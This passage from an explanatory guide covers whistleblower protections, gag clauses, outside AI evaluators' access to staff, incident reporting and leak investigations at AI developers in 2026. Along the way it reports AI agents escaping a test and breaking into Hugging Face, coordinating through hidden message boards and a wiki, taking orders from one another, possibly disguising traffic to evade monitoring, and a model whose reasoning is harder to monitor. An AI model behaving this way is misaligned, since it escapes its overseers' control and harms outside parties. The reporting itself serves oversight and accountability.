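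The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, or to an outside evaluator such as METR unless the company gives permission. It requires a suspected violation of law, so a danger that breaks no law isn't enough. It also doesn't excuse breaking into files that Dana has no right to open.

Employees should be careful about how many documents they take, as a Massachusetts case shows. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, a manager who had carried documents out of the office shortly after its lawyers interviewed him in an internal inquiry. He said he had given them to his own lawyer to report unlawful practices. The judge ordered him to return the documents and refused to dismiss the claim on the basis of the immunity, because nobody had yet established what they contained or how he meant to use them. Dana would be safer giving her lawyer a description and a few relevant records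 than a copy of the whole log archive.

Employers must mention the immunity in any contract governing an employee's or contractor's use of confidential information, or refer there to a policy that explains it. An employer that leaves this out can still sue, but under the federal statute it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from a person who never got the notice.

### California's limits on gag clauses

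California gives Owen and Dana more freedom to talk than federal law does. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code bars employers from adopting any rule that stops employees from reporting a suspected violation of law to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or power to investigate. SB 53 also bars frontier developers from using a policy or contract to stop covered employees from disclosing a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Neither statute protects disclosures to the press.

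Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers, including those of supervisors, to require silence about working conditions, though it doesn't allow employees to reveal trade secrets or privileged information. In 2020 a California appeals court let employees pursue claims that Google's confidentiality rules violated state laws of this kind, rejecting Google's argument that such disputes belonged to the federal labour board. Californian employees will therefore still be able to sue under state law if the board becomes more tolerant of secrecy.

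Since 2022, California has also prohibited separation agreements that stop former employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and any non-disparagement term must state that such disclosure is allowed. The employer must tell the person that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. An employer can still pay a former employee to keep quiet about lawful conduct, such as a rushed but legal product launch.

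British law voids any agreement to the extent that it would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. Under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, people who make a protected report aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach they reported.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in spring 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which included a non-disparagement term. On 11 May he confirmed this on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, and wrote that the equity he expected to lose by not signing was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

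Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that people who signed could never publicly criticise OpenAI, do anything that might damage its finances or reputation, or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned by working there. OpenAI had apparently used such terms since 2017. Because signatories could not discuss the agreement, hardly anyone outside knew about the practice until someone gave up their equity.

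OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day Sam Altman announced that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity, apologised, and wrote that he had not known the documents allowed it. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions. In a memo to former employees, OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people who had signed them, unless the obligation was mutual.

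OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's equity, which may well be true, but an employee deciding whether to sign could not know that it never would. A LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. Only five have publicly confirmed their release, but this is weak evidence about whether the others were released, since most people have no reason to announce it.

On 4 June, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism of the company over AI risks, create anonymous reporting channels, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

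The last request remains the most controversial. An employee who publishes details of a dangerous capability may help competitors or people who want to use it. But the signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 has since addressed part of that objection in California by protecting some reports of danger to the authorities, though it does not protect publication.

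In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards and seek its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, according to The Washington Post. The alleged consent requirement would closely resemble KBR's form. Five senators wrote to Altman, and Senator Chuck Grassley later asked how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities. Nobody has announced any SEC action on the complaint. OpenAI's published policy now confirms that employees may report to agencies such as the SEC.

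Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce them in old agreements.

These changes were voluntary. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that OpenAI's promise left the law unchanged, so another developer could propose terms just as broad. Even if a court would not enforce such terms, the threat of a lawsuit may keep a former employee quiet. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025, would make contractual waivers of its protections unenforceable.

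Meanwhile, labour law provides some protection. In the 2023 case McLaren Macomb, the Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement that broadly waives employees' rights under the Act. In April, the Board ruled unanimously that another company's severance terms on confidentiality and disparagement were too broad (NLRB, 2026). Carey is asking the Board to overturn McLaren Macomb as well.

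### Rewriting an interview instruction

Suppose that Owen's company, before it hired careful lawyers, had sent every witness this message:

> "This investigation is strictly confidential. You must not discuss the interview or the incident with anyone, inside or outside the company, without written permission from Legal. If you do, you may be dismissed."

A lawful version is longer:

> "Until we finish our interviews, which should be by next Friday, please don't compare memories of Sunday night with the other people we are interviewing, because we want each person's own account. Please also keep the lawyers' questions and your answers private, because that conversation is privileged. You can talk to anyone at any time about your pay, hours, any discipline you face or how we treat you in this inquiry. Please keep telling the response team whatever it needs to make the system safe. You can speak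 to your own lawyer, and you can report the facts to a government agency without asking or telling us. If you give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, you are not liable for that under trade-secret law. We will not punish you for doing any of this."

The ban on discussing the incident with anyone is now a request limited to one night, one group of people and roughly one week. The company states its reason because it may have to prove under Stericycle that it had one, and a reason it wrote down at the time will be more convincing than one it thinks of later. Only the request about the conversation with the lawyers has no end date, because privilege continues after the interviews end.

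The requirement to get permission from Legal is gone. It was the main fault in KBR's form, and an employee who has to ask permission also has to reveal that they are thinking of making a report. The company also doesn't ask Owen to tell it after he makes a report. Such a request would discourage him for the same reason.

The sentence on pay, hours and discipline reflects federal labour law and section 232.5 of California's Labor Code. Specific examples help because the Board considers a rule's own explanations when deciding how an employee would understand it. The Board has not promised that a vague line about respecting employees' legal rights will save a rule that is otherwise too broad.

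The company needs the sentence about the response team, although no statute requires it. Owen may know something that would stop the next escape, and he shouldn't have to wonder whether he could lose his job for mentioning it. The trade-secret sentence gives the notice that federal law calls for in confidentiality contracts. Owen's existing agreement still covers the company's code and model weights, so the message doesn't need to ban disclosing them again.

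Owen is unlikely to remember all of this after a difficult interview, so the lawyers should give him a copy to keep. They should also write to him when the interviews are over, because otherwise he will probably go on avoiding his colleagues long after the request has expired.

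## Letting outside investigators question staff, and publishing the findings

The instruction Owen received doesn't mention outside evaluators, independent bodies that a developer allows to examine its models, records or staff. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, is the evaluator that appears most often in the events of 2026. One of its researchers might spend a week at a desk near Owen's and ask him over coffee why he let the run continue.

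He may speak more freely to the evaluator than to the company's lawyers, because the evaluator can't dismiss him and isn't preparing the company's defence. But attorney-client privilege doesn't cover what he says, so a plaintiff or a state attorney general could demand the evaluator's notes. No rule requires the evaluator to give him anything like an Upjohn warning, and the evaluator usually intends to publish.

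Owen also has less legal protection, because neither the federal trade-secret immunity nor SB 53 covers a conversation with an evaluator. He therefore depends almost entirely on his employer's permission to talk.

### The terms of the Hugging Face review

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead the inquiries into the worst cases, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

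The next day METR accepted a much smaller job at OpenAI. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, were to work at OpenAI's offices for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out late May, when an internal team first noticed the agents' message board. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether the test had encouraged this behaviour. None concerned what OpenAI's employees had known or decided. Safeguards, planned fixes and OpenAI's own inquiry were out of scope.

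METR asked to speak to researchers who were investigating the incident and questioned nine of them in some depth, more for their expertise than for what they remembered. It had no mandate to ask the on-call staff about their advice of 27 June, or to ask anyone why the tests restarted on 7 July.

The nine researchers' answers still went beyond the agreed questions. Several told METR that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might partly explain why they took orders from one another. METR published both remarks but could not pursue the second, because the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

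Questioning staff also improved the evidence. For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts of agents' work. On the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could miss agents involved in other ways. METR noted this gap in its second draft, and OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly. METR estimates that the final collection holds a bit over 90% of the agents' message board activity in the main week. OpenAI deserves credit for the third visit, but METR had no right to one, and without it the published findings would have rested on the transcripts OpenAI first picked.

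### Redactions, and METR's reasons for accepting them

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the review, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

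The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which four developers opened their internal models to examination, carries a similar statement. Such statements are useful because readers who can't see the redacted text at least learn how much the evaluator thinks it matters.

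These terms were better than those of June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the whole post on METR's evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In August the company could remove information, but METR had not given it a general veto over the conclusions. METR did change some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

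METR explained in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that it didn't want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents or inviting outsiders to investigate the next one. It acknowledged that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive claims. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

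Critics objected that the team was too small, the dates too narrow and the list of questions closed. They also pointed out that OpenAI could decline to invite METR again if it disliked the result. Because time was limited and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the reviewers relied on AI agents to read them. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR wrote in its report that nobody could have done the work in that time without the agents. Both points are fair, and more days on site would have solved much of the problem.

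The investigation's narrow scope looked worse in September, when Fortune (2026) reported that a group called Nightingale had found OpenAI's agents also leaving one another messages on a German wiki. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and Nightingale inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose this. If Nightingale is right, some employees knew of a related episode during METR's investigation, but METR's agreement excluded the question of whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern.

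Some critics prefer the model of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. The board decides what to examine and can compel witnesses to testify. A witness may bring one representative of their choice, and nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. An AI engineer who talks to an evaluator has neither safeguard, so giving evaluators the board's powers without adding these safeguards would leave employees worse off.

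### Speaking to evaluators in private

METR was already using interviews in its work before the Hugging Face incident. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR unredacted documents and written answers, and let it interview key employees.

A year later METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Privacy matters a good deal to someone in Owen's position, because he would find it much harder to say that his manager had told him to ignore a noisy alert if the manager were in the room than simply to explain the alert.

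Even a private interview may not stay anonymous. METR attributed the comment about training agents to collaborate to "one researcher", but it had spoken to nine, so their colleagues could probably guess who said it. Before answering questions, an employee should ask whether the evaluator will name them, who will see the notes and whether the company will review the draft. If the company will review it, the employee should assume that the company will read any distinctive remark before the public does.

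### What Anthropic and OpenAI now allow

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Under the final terms Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the withheld text.

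Because the scope includes "practices", METR could examine how Anthropic's employees responded to an incident, which the OpenAI review could not do. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Staff may not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

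If Owen worked there, he could tell METR about his decision on Sunday night but not about his interview with the company's lawyers. The architecture category is harder for an engineer to apply, because honestly explaining why a model behaved oddly may involve describing its design. Reuters' sources described this overlap between trade secrets and risk as a sticking point in earlier negotiations.

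Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow studies and need approval to publish. Anthropic decides which level each evaluator gets, but it requires evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding Anthropic shares (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*).

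In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI said assessors would get some of the resources its researchers use, including "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The terms differ by assessor.

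| Arrangement | Size | Which staff outsiders may question | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 3 people, 6 days | Researchers investigating the incident, on request | Findings, after OpenAI redacts non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 people | Staff generally, outside the excluded topics | Findings without approval, after narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
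| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | 6 people, 4 months | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, with limits on using what employees said |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | 6 weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI approves beforehand | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's part of the OpenAI pilot focuses on misbehaviour in one large training run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers find faults in models during training.

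Apollo, a research group that tests whether models deceive their developers, has a published rule that it can't publish information from a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

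The rule makes some sense, because employees speculate and a public report shouldn't present one engineer's guess as a fact about the company. But to get confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. If OpenAI approved only a handful of people for interview, it may easily work out who said it. A promise from OpenAI not to ask for the source's identity or act on it would fix this, but Apollo's published summary does not mention one.

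Assessors also have trouble reaching anyone OpenAI has not approved. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which appears to retell an NPR report, assessors may hold substantive conversations with a list of approved staff, and must involve OpenAI's management before speaking to anyone else. Pravda.ru is a weak source, but the restriction fits the terms that Apollo and Transluce announced. An engineer who isn't on the list would need courage to volunteer, knowing that managers will hear of the request.

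According to Pravda.ru, OpenAI responded that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It is right about the standards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). But Anthropic's agreement shows that a developer can go much further without waiting for a standard.

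In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but thought it fell well short of Altman's pledge. Assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled that outside auditors bargained for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly, and recalled asking colleagues why they were having these conversations at all. Balesni is in dispute with the company, but the published terms support the complaint about access.

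### Rules for an employee liaison

An employee who works with evaluators every day faces more risk, and needs clearer rules, than one who answers a few questions. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the METR review, was among the researchers the company later dismissed over alleged improper sharing of information.

Suppose that Owen's company invites an evaluator to examine the escape and appoints Priya, an engineer on another team, as liaison. Dana knows the logs better, but the company is investigating her over the network setting. Priya should receive something like this before the first meeting:

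> "From 7 to 18 December you are our contact for the evaluator's review. You may give its three named researchers the test logs, the alert history and the network settings, and explain them in your own words. Use the shared project workspace for files and messages. Please don't share customer data, conversations with our lawyers, model weights or model architecture. For anything else, ask the head of safety research, or her deputy if she is away. One of them will answer in writing within a working day. If you share something by mistake, tell one of them the same day. We will treat it as an honest error unless you hid it. None of this limits your right to report a concern to a government agency."

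The names show who may receive the information, and the dates show when the permission ends. A single workspace protects both Priya and the company because either can later check the record of what she sent, whereas with private messaging apps she would have to rely on memory.

The list of topics will never be complete. If an evaluator asks Priya at dinner how the company trained the model, she should say that she will find out whether she can answer. If a senior researcher tells her in the corridor to send over the training notes, she should ask the named person to confirm it by email, because the senior researcher may lack the authority or may remember the conversation differently in a month. A chief executive's public promise of broad access doesn't replace written authorisation either. At OpenAI in the autumn, employees could read both Altman's pledge and the narrower agreements under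 negotiation, and they needed a written authorisation to know which applied to their own conversations.

A rule that makes Priya wait for permission can also let the company stall. The company should record each refusal or late reply, and let the evaluator publish how many there were and their general subjects. Priya shouldn't sit in on interviews with Owen or Dana, because her job is to arrange access and she reports to the people the interviews may criticise.

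Evaluators need rules as well. METR (2026) publishes its measures for protecting companies' confidential information, which include automatic monitoring for unauthorised access and a security audit at least once a year. These measures protect details about models. Priya's employer should ask evaluators to protect interview notes as carefully, and to delete them by a set date unless a court or investigator has demanded them.

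### Reports to regulators

Evaluators choose their own questions within the agreed scope, whereas regulators receive the information a statute specifies. Under SB 53, a developer's report of a critical safety incident gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but the form doesn't require employees' names. California exempts these reports from public records requests, although officials can still use them.

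The definition covers fewer events than its name suggests. It includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The remaining category requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

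In Dana's case nobody was hurt, so only deception could make the escape reportable under this law. The company probably has nothing to report if the model just used the network setting she had loosened, but it may have to report within 15 days if the model disguised its traffic to look like Owen's false alarms. The logs may show which happened, but Dana and Owen can explain what the normal settings and alerts looked like, and the lawyers need their accounts before the deadline. This is one reason to question engineers early, and not to leave it to a manager who wants to avoid a report.

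The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for a first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code also asks for the chain of events and the root cause, so a report can describe employees' decisions even when it doesn't name them.

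It is less clear whether the Act covers an agent that escapes from a test, because the Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. A developer could argue that the test was exempt, and a regulator could answer that the harm occurred outside the laboratory, to a company that had never agreed to take part.

### Giving a regulator the facts without the interview notes

A company can describe what happened without handing over its lawyers' notes. It has a strong reason to withhold them, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Pacific Pictures* that giving privileged material to prosecutors waives the privilege, even if they promise confidentiality. California's state courts take a similar view. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), an appeals court held that a drug distributor had waived its protection by giving its lawyers' report and interview memoranda to federal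 authorities under confidentiality agreements, so shareholders could obtain them too.

Giving investigators an oral summary of interview notes, instead of the notes themselves, may not keep the notes private. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a law firm had given the SEC oral summaries of its interviews with a cable company's witnesses. A federal magistrate judge in Florida found this little different from handing over the documents, and ordered the firm to give the interview material to the people the SEC was suing.

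If a company gives an outside evaluator such as METR a lawyer's memorandum of Owen's interview, the company probably loses attorney-client privilege over it, because METR isn't helping the lawyers to advise the company. Work-product protection may survive. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Sanmina* (2020) that disclosure to a third party ends that protection only if the third party is an adversary or the disclosure makes it substantially more likely that an adversary will get the material. Few companies would want to rely on this when the evaluator publishes its findings, which helps to explain why Anthropic doesn't give METR access to privileged information.

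The safer course is to give the regulator or evaluator the logs, a chronology drawn from them and a list of the people who know the facts. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors not to ask for a waiver of privilege. If an investigator needs Owen's account, they can interview him. He can then bring his own lawyer, correct mistakes as he goes and answer for his own words rather than a memorandum he has never read.

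## Investigating an employee suspected of a leak or breach of policy

Priya would most need her written authorisation if a news site published secret information about her company's models a month after the evaluator's visit. Investigators looking for the source would start with employees who talk to outsiders, so she would be near the top of their list. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face incident, was in that position in September 2026. Around 1 October, after a leak inquiry, OpenAI dismissed him and two other members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

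OpenAI says the employees mishandled sensitive information. The employees say this was a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

### How the three came under suspicion

On 1 September The Information reported that a new technique had made Astra, then OpenAI's latest model, more powerful but its thinking less visible. Models like Astra write out their reasoning as they work, in a "chain of thought" that people and monitoring programs can read. Investigators learned much of what they know about the attack on Hugging Face from such texts.

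According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, the technique passes information from a later layer of the model back to an earlier one, so the model can do more computing before it writes anything. Rivals would like to copy the design, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to protect it. But when a model writes less, its overseers have less to check. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for Astra that the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the story "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

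Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper urging developers to keep this reasoning readable, and Wang was a co-author. The Wall Street Journal's account of their last months at OpenAI appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also worked on METR's review, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt, through OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging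 app.

Investigators therefore had ordinary reasons to look at the researchers, who understood the subject of the story, cared about it, and knew an outsider campaigning on it. But a manager tired of hearing about the subject would have picked out the same people. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and the three deny being its source.

### Searching the company's own records

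An investigator usually begins by listing the unpublished details in a story and checking who had access to each. Suppose the story about Priya's company contains two such details. Access records show that 140 employees opened the document containing one, and 45 attended the meeting that covered the other. Twelve did both, including Priya and one other person who regularly talks to outsiders.

An investigator can reasonably look harder at the other person if nothing in their job explains the contact. Priya talks to outsiders because the company told her to, and she would have done so whether or not she was the leaker. The number of her messages to the evaluator is therefore almost no evidence of whether she leaked, though what she wrote in them might be. The same reasoning applies to Korbak, whose contact with METR's team was part of his work.

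The twelve may not include the leaker. Access records don't show what a director said at dinner or what a contractor overheard, and reporters often piece a story together from several people who each know a little.

OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks, which would make this kind of comparison much faster. Only one anonymous source has described the tool, and nobody has published how often it identifies the wrong person. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have publicly connected it with the dismissals.

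A tool that ranks employees as possible sources of a leak will nearly always rank someone as the most likely, even when the real source never opened a file. If it can read messages, it may also rank people by how strongly they agree with the leaked story, which would direct suspicion at internal critics. Before relying on the tool, a company could test it on past leaks whose source is known and record how many innocent people it ranked highly. Investigators should treat its output as a list of people to check.

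American law does little to limit searches of a company's own systems. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), a California appeals court held that an employee who had agreed to monitoring had no reasonable expectation of privacy even in a company computer he used at home. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), another California case, an employee had emailed her lawyer from her work account, and the court let her employer use the emails against her. An employee under investigation is therefore safer contacting a lawyer from a personal device and account.

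European employers have to be more open about monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had dismissed him after reading his chat messages. One reason was that the Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had warned him how closely it would monitor him.

### Asking an employee to unlock a personal phone

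Within weeks of the Astra story, an OpenAI official announced the leak inquiry to staff. The company's global security investigations team then called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the team told them it suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read their Signal messages to him. According to the Hindustan Times article, security officers saw that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically.

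Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from requiring or asking employees to disclose the password to their personal social media, open it in the employer's presence or reveal what it contains. The statute's definition of social media includes text messages, instant messages and email, so it covers a Signal chat.

The section makes an exception for misconduct investigations, preserving an employer's right to ask for personal social media that it reasonably believes is relevant to an allegation of misconduct or lawbreaking. The employer may use the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. OpenAI would presumably rely on this exception. If it had real grounds to suspect Greenblatt, it had a reason to ask for chats with him.

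But the exception refers to asking an employee to "divulge" relevant material and does not mention passwords or searching an unlocked phone. Asking to see one conversation from a stated period is fairly safe legally, but taking the phone and scrolling through it is a legal risk because courts have given little guidance on how far the exception goes.

The statute forbids punishing an employee for refusing an unlawful request, but it does not protect refusing a lawful one. If investigators asked for Priya's phone, she could not be sure whether the request was lawful. Instead of refusing outright, she could ask them to put the request in writing, with the names and dates they are interested in, and offer to open the relevant conversation herself with her lawyer present. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the three that they could refuse.

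An employee's agreement under pressure may not count as consent. In *Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group* (2009), a New Jersey restaurant worker gave a manager her password to a private online group because she feared trouble if she didn't. A jury found that managers had violated the federal Stored Communications Act by using the password.

Priya's phone may also contain messages to her doctor, her lawyer, colleagues who are organising over their working conditions, or a regulator. An investigator who sees that she has contacted the state attorney general knows she is a whistleblower. If the company dismisses her a week later, it will have trouble arguing that it didn't know. A careful company would have someone outside the inquiry review the phone and pass on only the messages covered by the request.

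In a November countersuit, OpenAI accused Apple of encouraging staff to use personal Apple devices and accounts for work, and of continuing to access them after people left. OpenAI claimed that this let Apple "monitor and ensnare departing employees", according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. Apple, which accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets, called the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case. OpenAI's investigators asked current employees openly for access, which is better than monitoring people who have left. But employees who could lose their jobs for refusing may not feel they have much choice.

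### Disappearing messages

Balesni and Korbak say that one reason OpenAI leaders gave for dismissing them was their use of disappearing messages. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal for this work, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak answered that Silicon Valley regards disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice". They do protect conversations if a phone is stolen, but investigators can't read the deleted messages either, and the researchers can't use them to show that they were innocent.

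OpenAI also had a legal reason to want the messages, unrelated to The Information. American companies must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records once they expect a lawsuit. In 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Google had failed to do this because it let employees decide whether to keep their internal chats, many of which were automatically deleted after 24 hours. OpenAI could expect lawsuits as soon as it learned in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and in the week of its August report several state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Korbak's messages about the break-in to a member of METR's team may have been among the records OpenAI needed to keep.

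The company would have a much stronger case if it had told staff to keep such messages and Korbak had ignored the instruction. The published accounts don't mention such an instruction. If OpenAI gave none, or if executives also used disappearing messages without consequences, using them is a poor reason to dismiss anyone.

The date the employee turned the setting on also matters. Someone who has used it for years with every contact has a habit, but if Priya switched it on the afternoon the company announced a leak inquiry, she would have to explain why. If a government inquiry was also likely, she could face prosecution as well as dismissal, because destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

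### Telling the employee what the allegation is

Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. In the United States, private employers usually don't have to provide one. They don't have to tell an at-will employee the allegation before the interview, or give a reason for the dismissal.

The law limits how employers can conduct the interview. Federal law generally bans private employers from using lie detectors, with a narrow exception for investigations of theft and similar losses, and California bars them from requiring such tests. Employers may not hold anyone by force. In *Fermino v. Fedco* (1994), the California Supreme Court allowed a shop clerk to sue for false imprisonment. She said that security staff had kept her in a windowless room for more than an hour over a $4.95 sale.

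Employees with a contract that requires good cause for dismissal have more protection. The same court ruled in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998) that the employer doesn't have to prove that the misconduct happened, but must have concluded that it did honestly and on substantial evidence, after an adequate investigation in which it told the employee of the allegation and gave them a chance to respond. Most AI developers avoid this duty by hiring people at will, but any of them could adopt it as a decent minimum.

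A dismissed employee in California can try to obtain the reasons indirectly:

- The employer must let a former employee inspect their personnel file within 30 days of a written request, but it may withhold records of an investigation into a possible crime. A company that suspects theft of trade secrets may try to use this exception.
- California's privacy law gives employees of large companies a right to much of the personal information held about them, subject to exceptions such as privileged material.
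- If an outside investigation firm's report led to the dismissal, federal law may require the employer to give the employee a summary of its substance. The three researchers probably can't use this rule because OpenAI's own security team investigated them.

Under the code of practice that British employment tribunals take into account, employers should put the allegation in writing, give the employee time to prepare for a hearing and allow an appeal. An employee dismissed after the qualifying period can also request written reasons, which the employer must supply within 14 days. In Germany, a dismissal is void if the employer hasn't first explained its reasons to the works council, where one exists.

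### The dismissals

About a week after the phone inspections, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. On 8 October all three described what they had been told.

| Employee | Role | Reason OpenAI gave in person, according to the employee | The employee's answer |
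|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Safety researcher, technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR, without details | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Safety researcher who helped to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean leaking secrets | He removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
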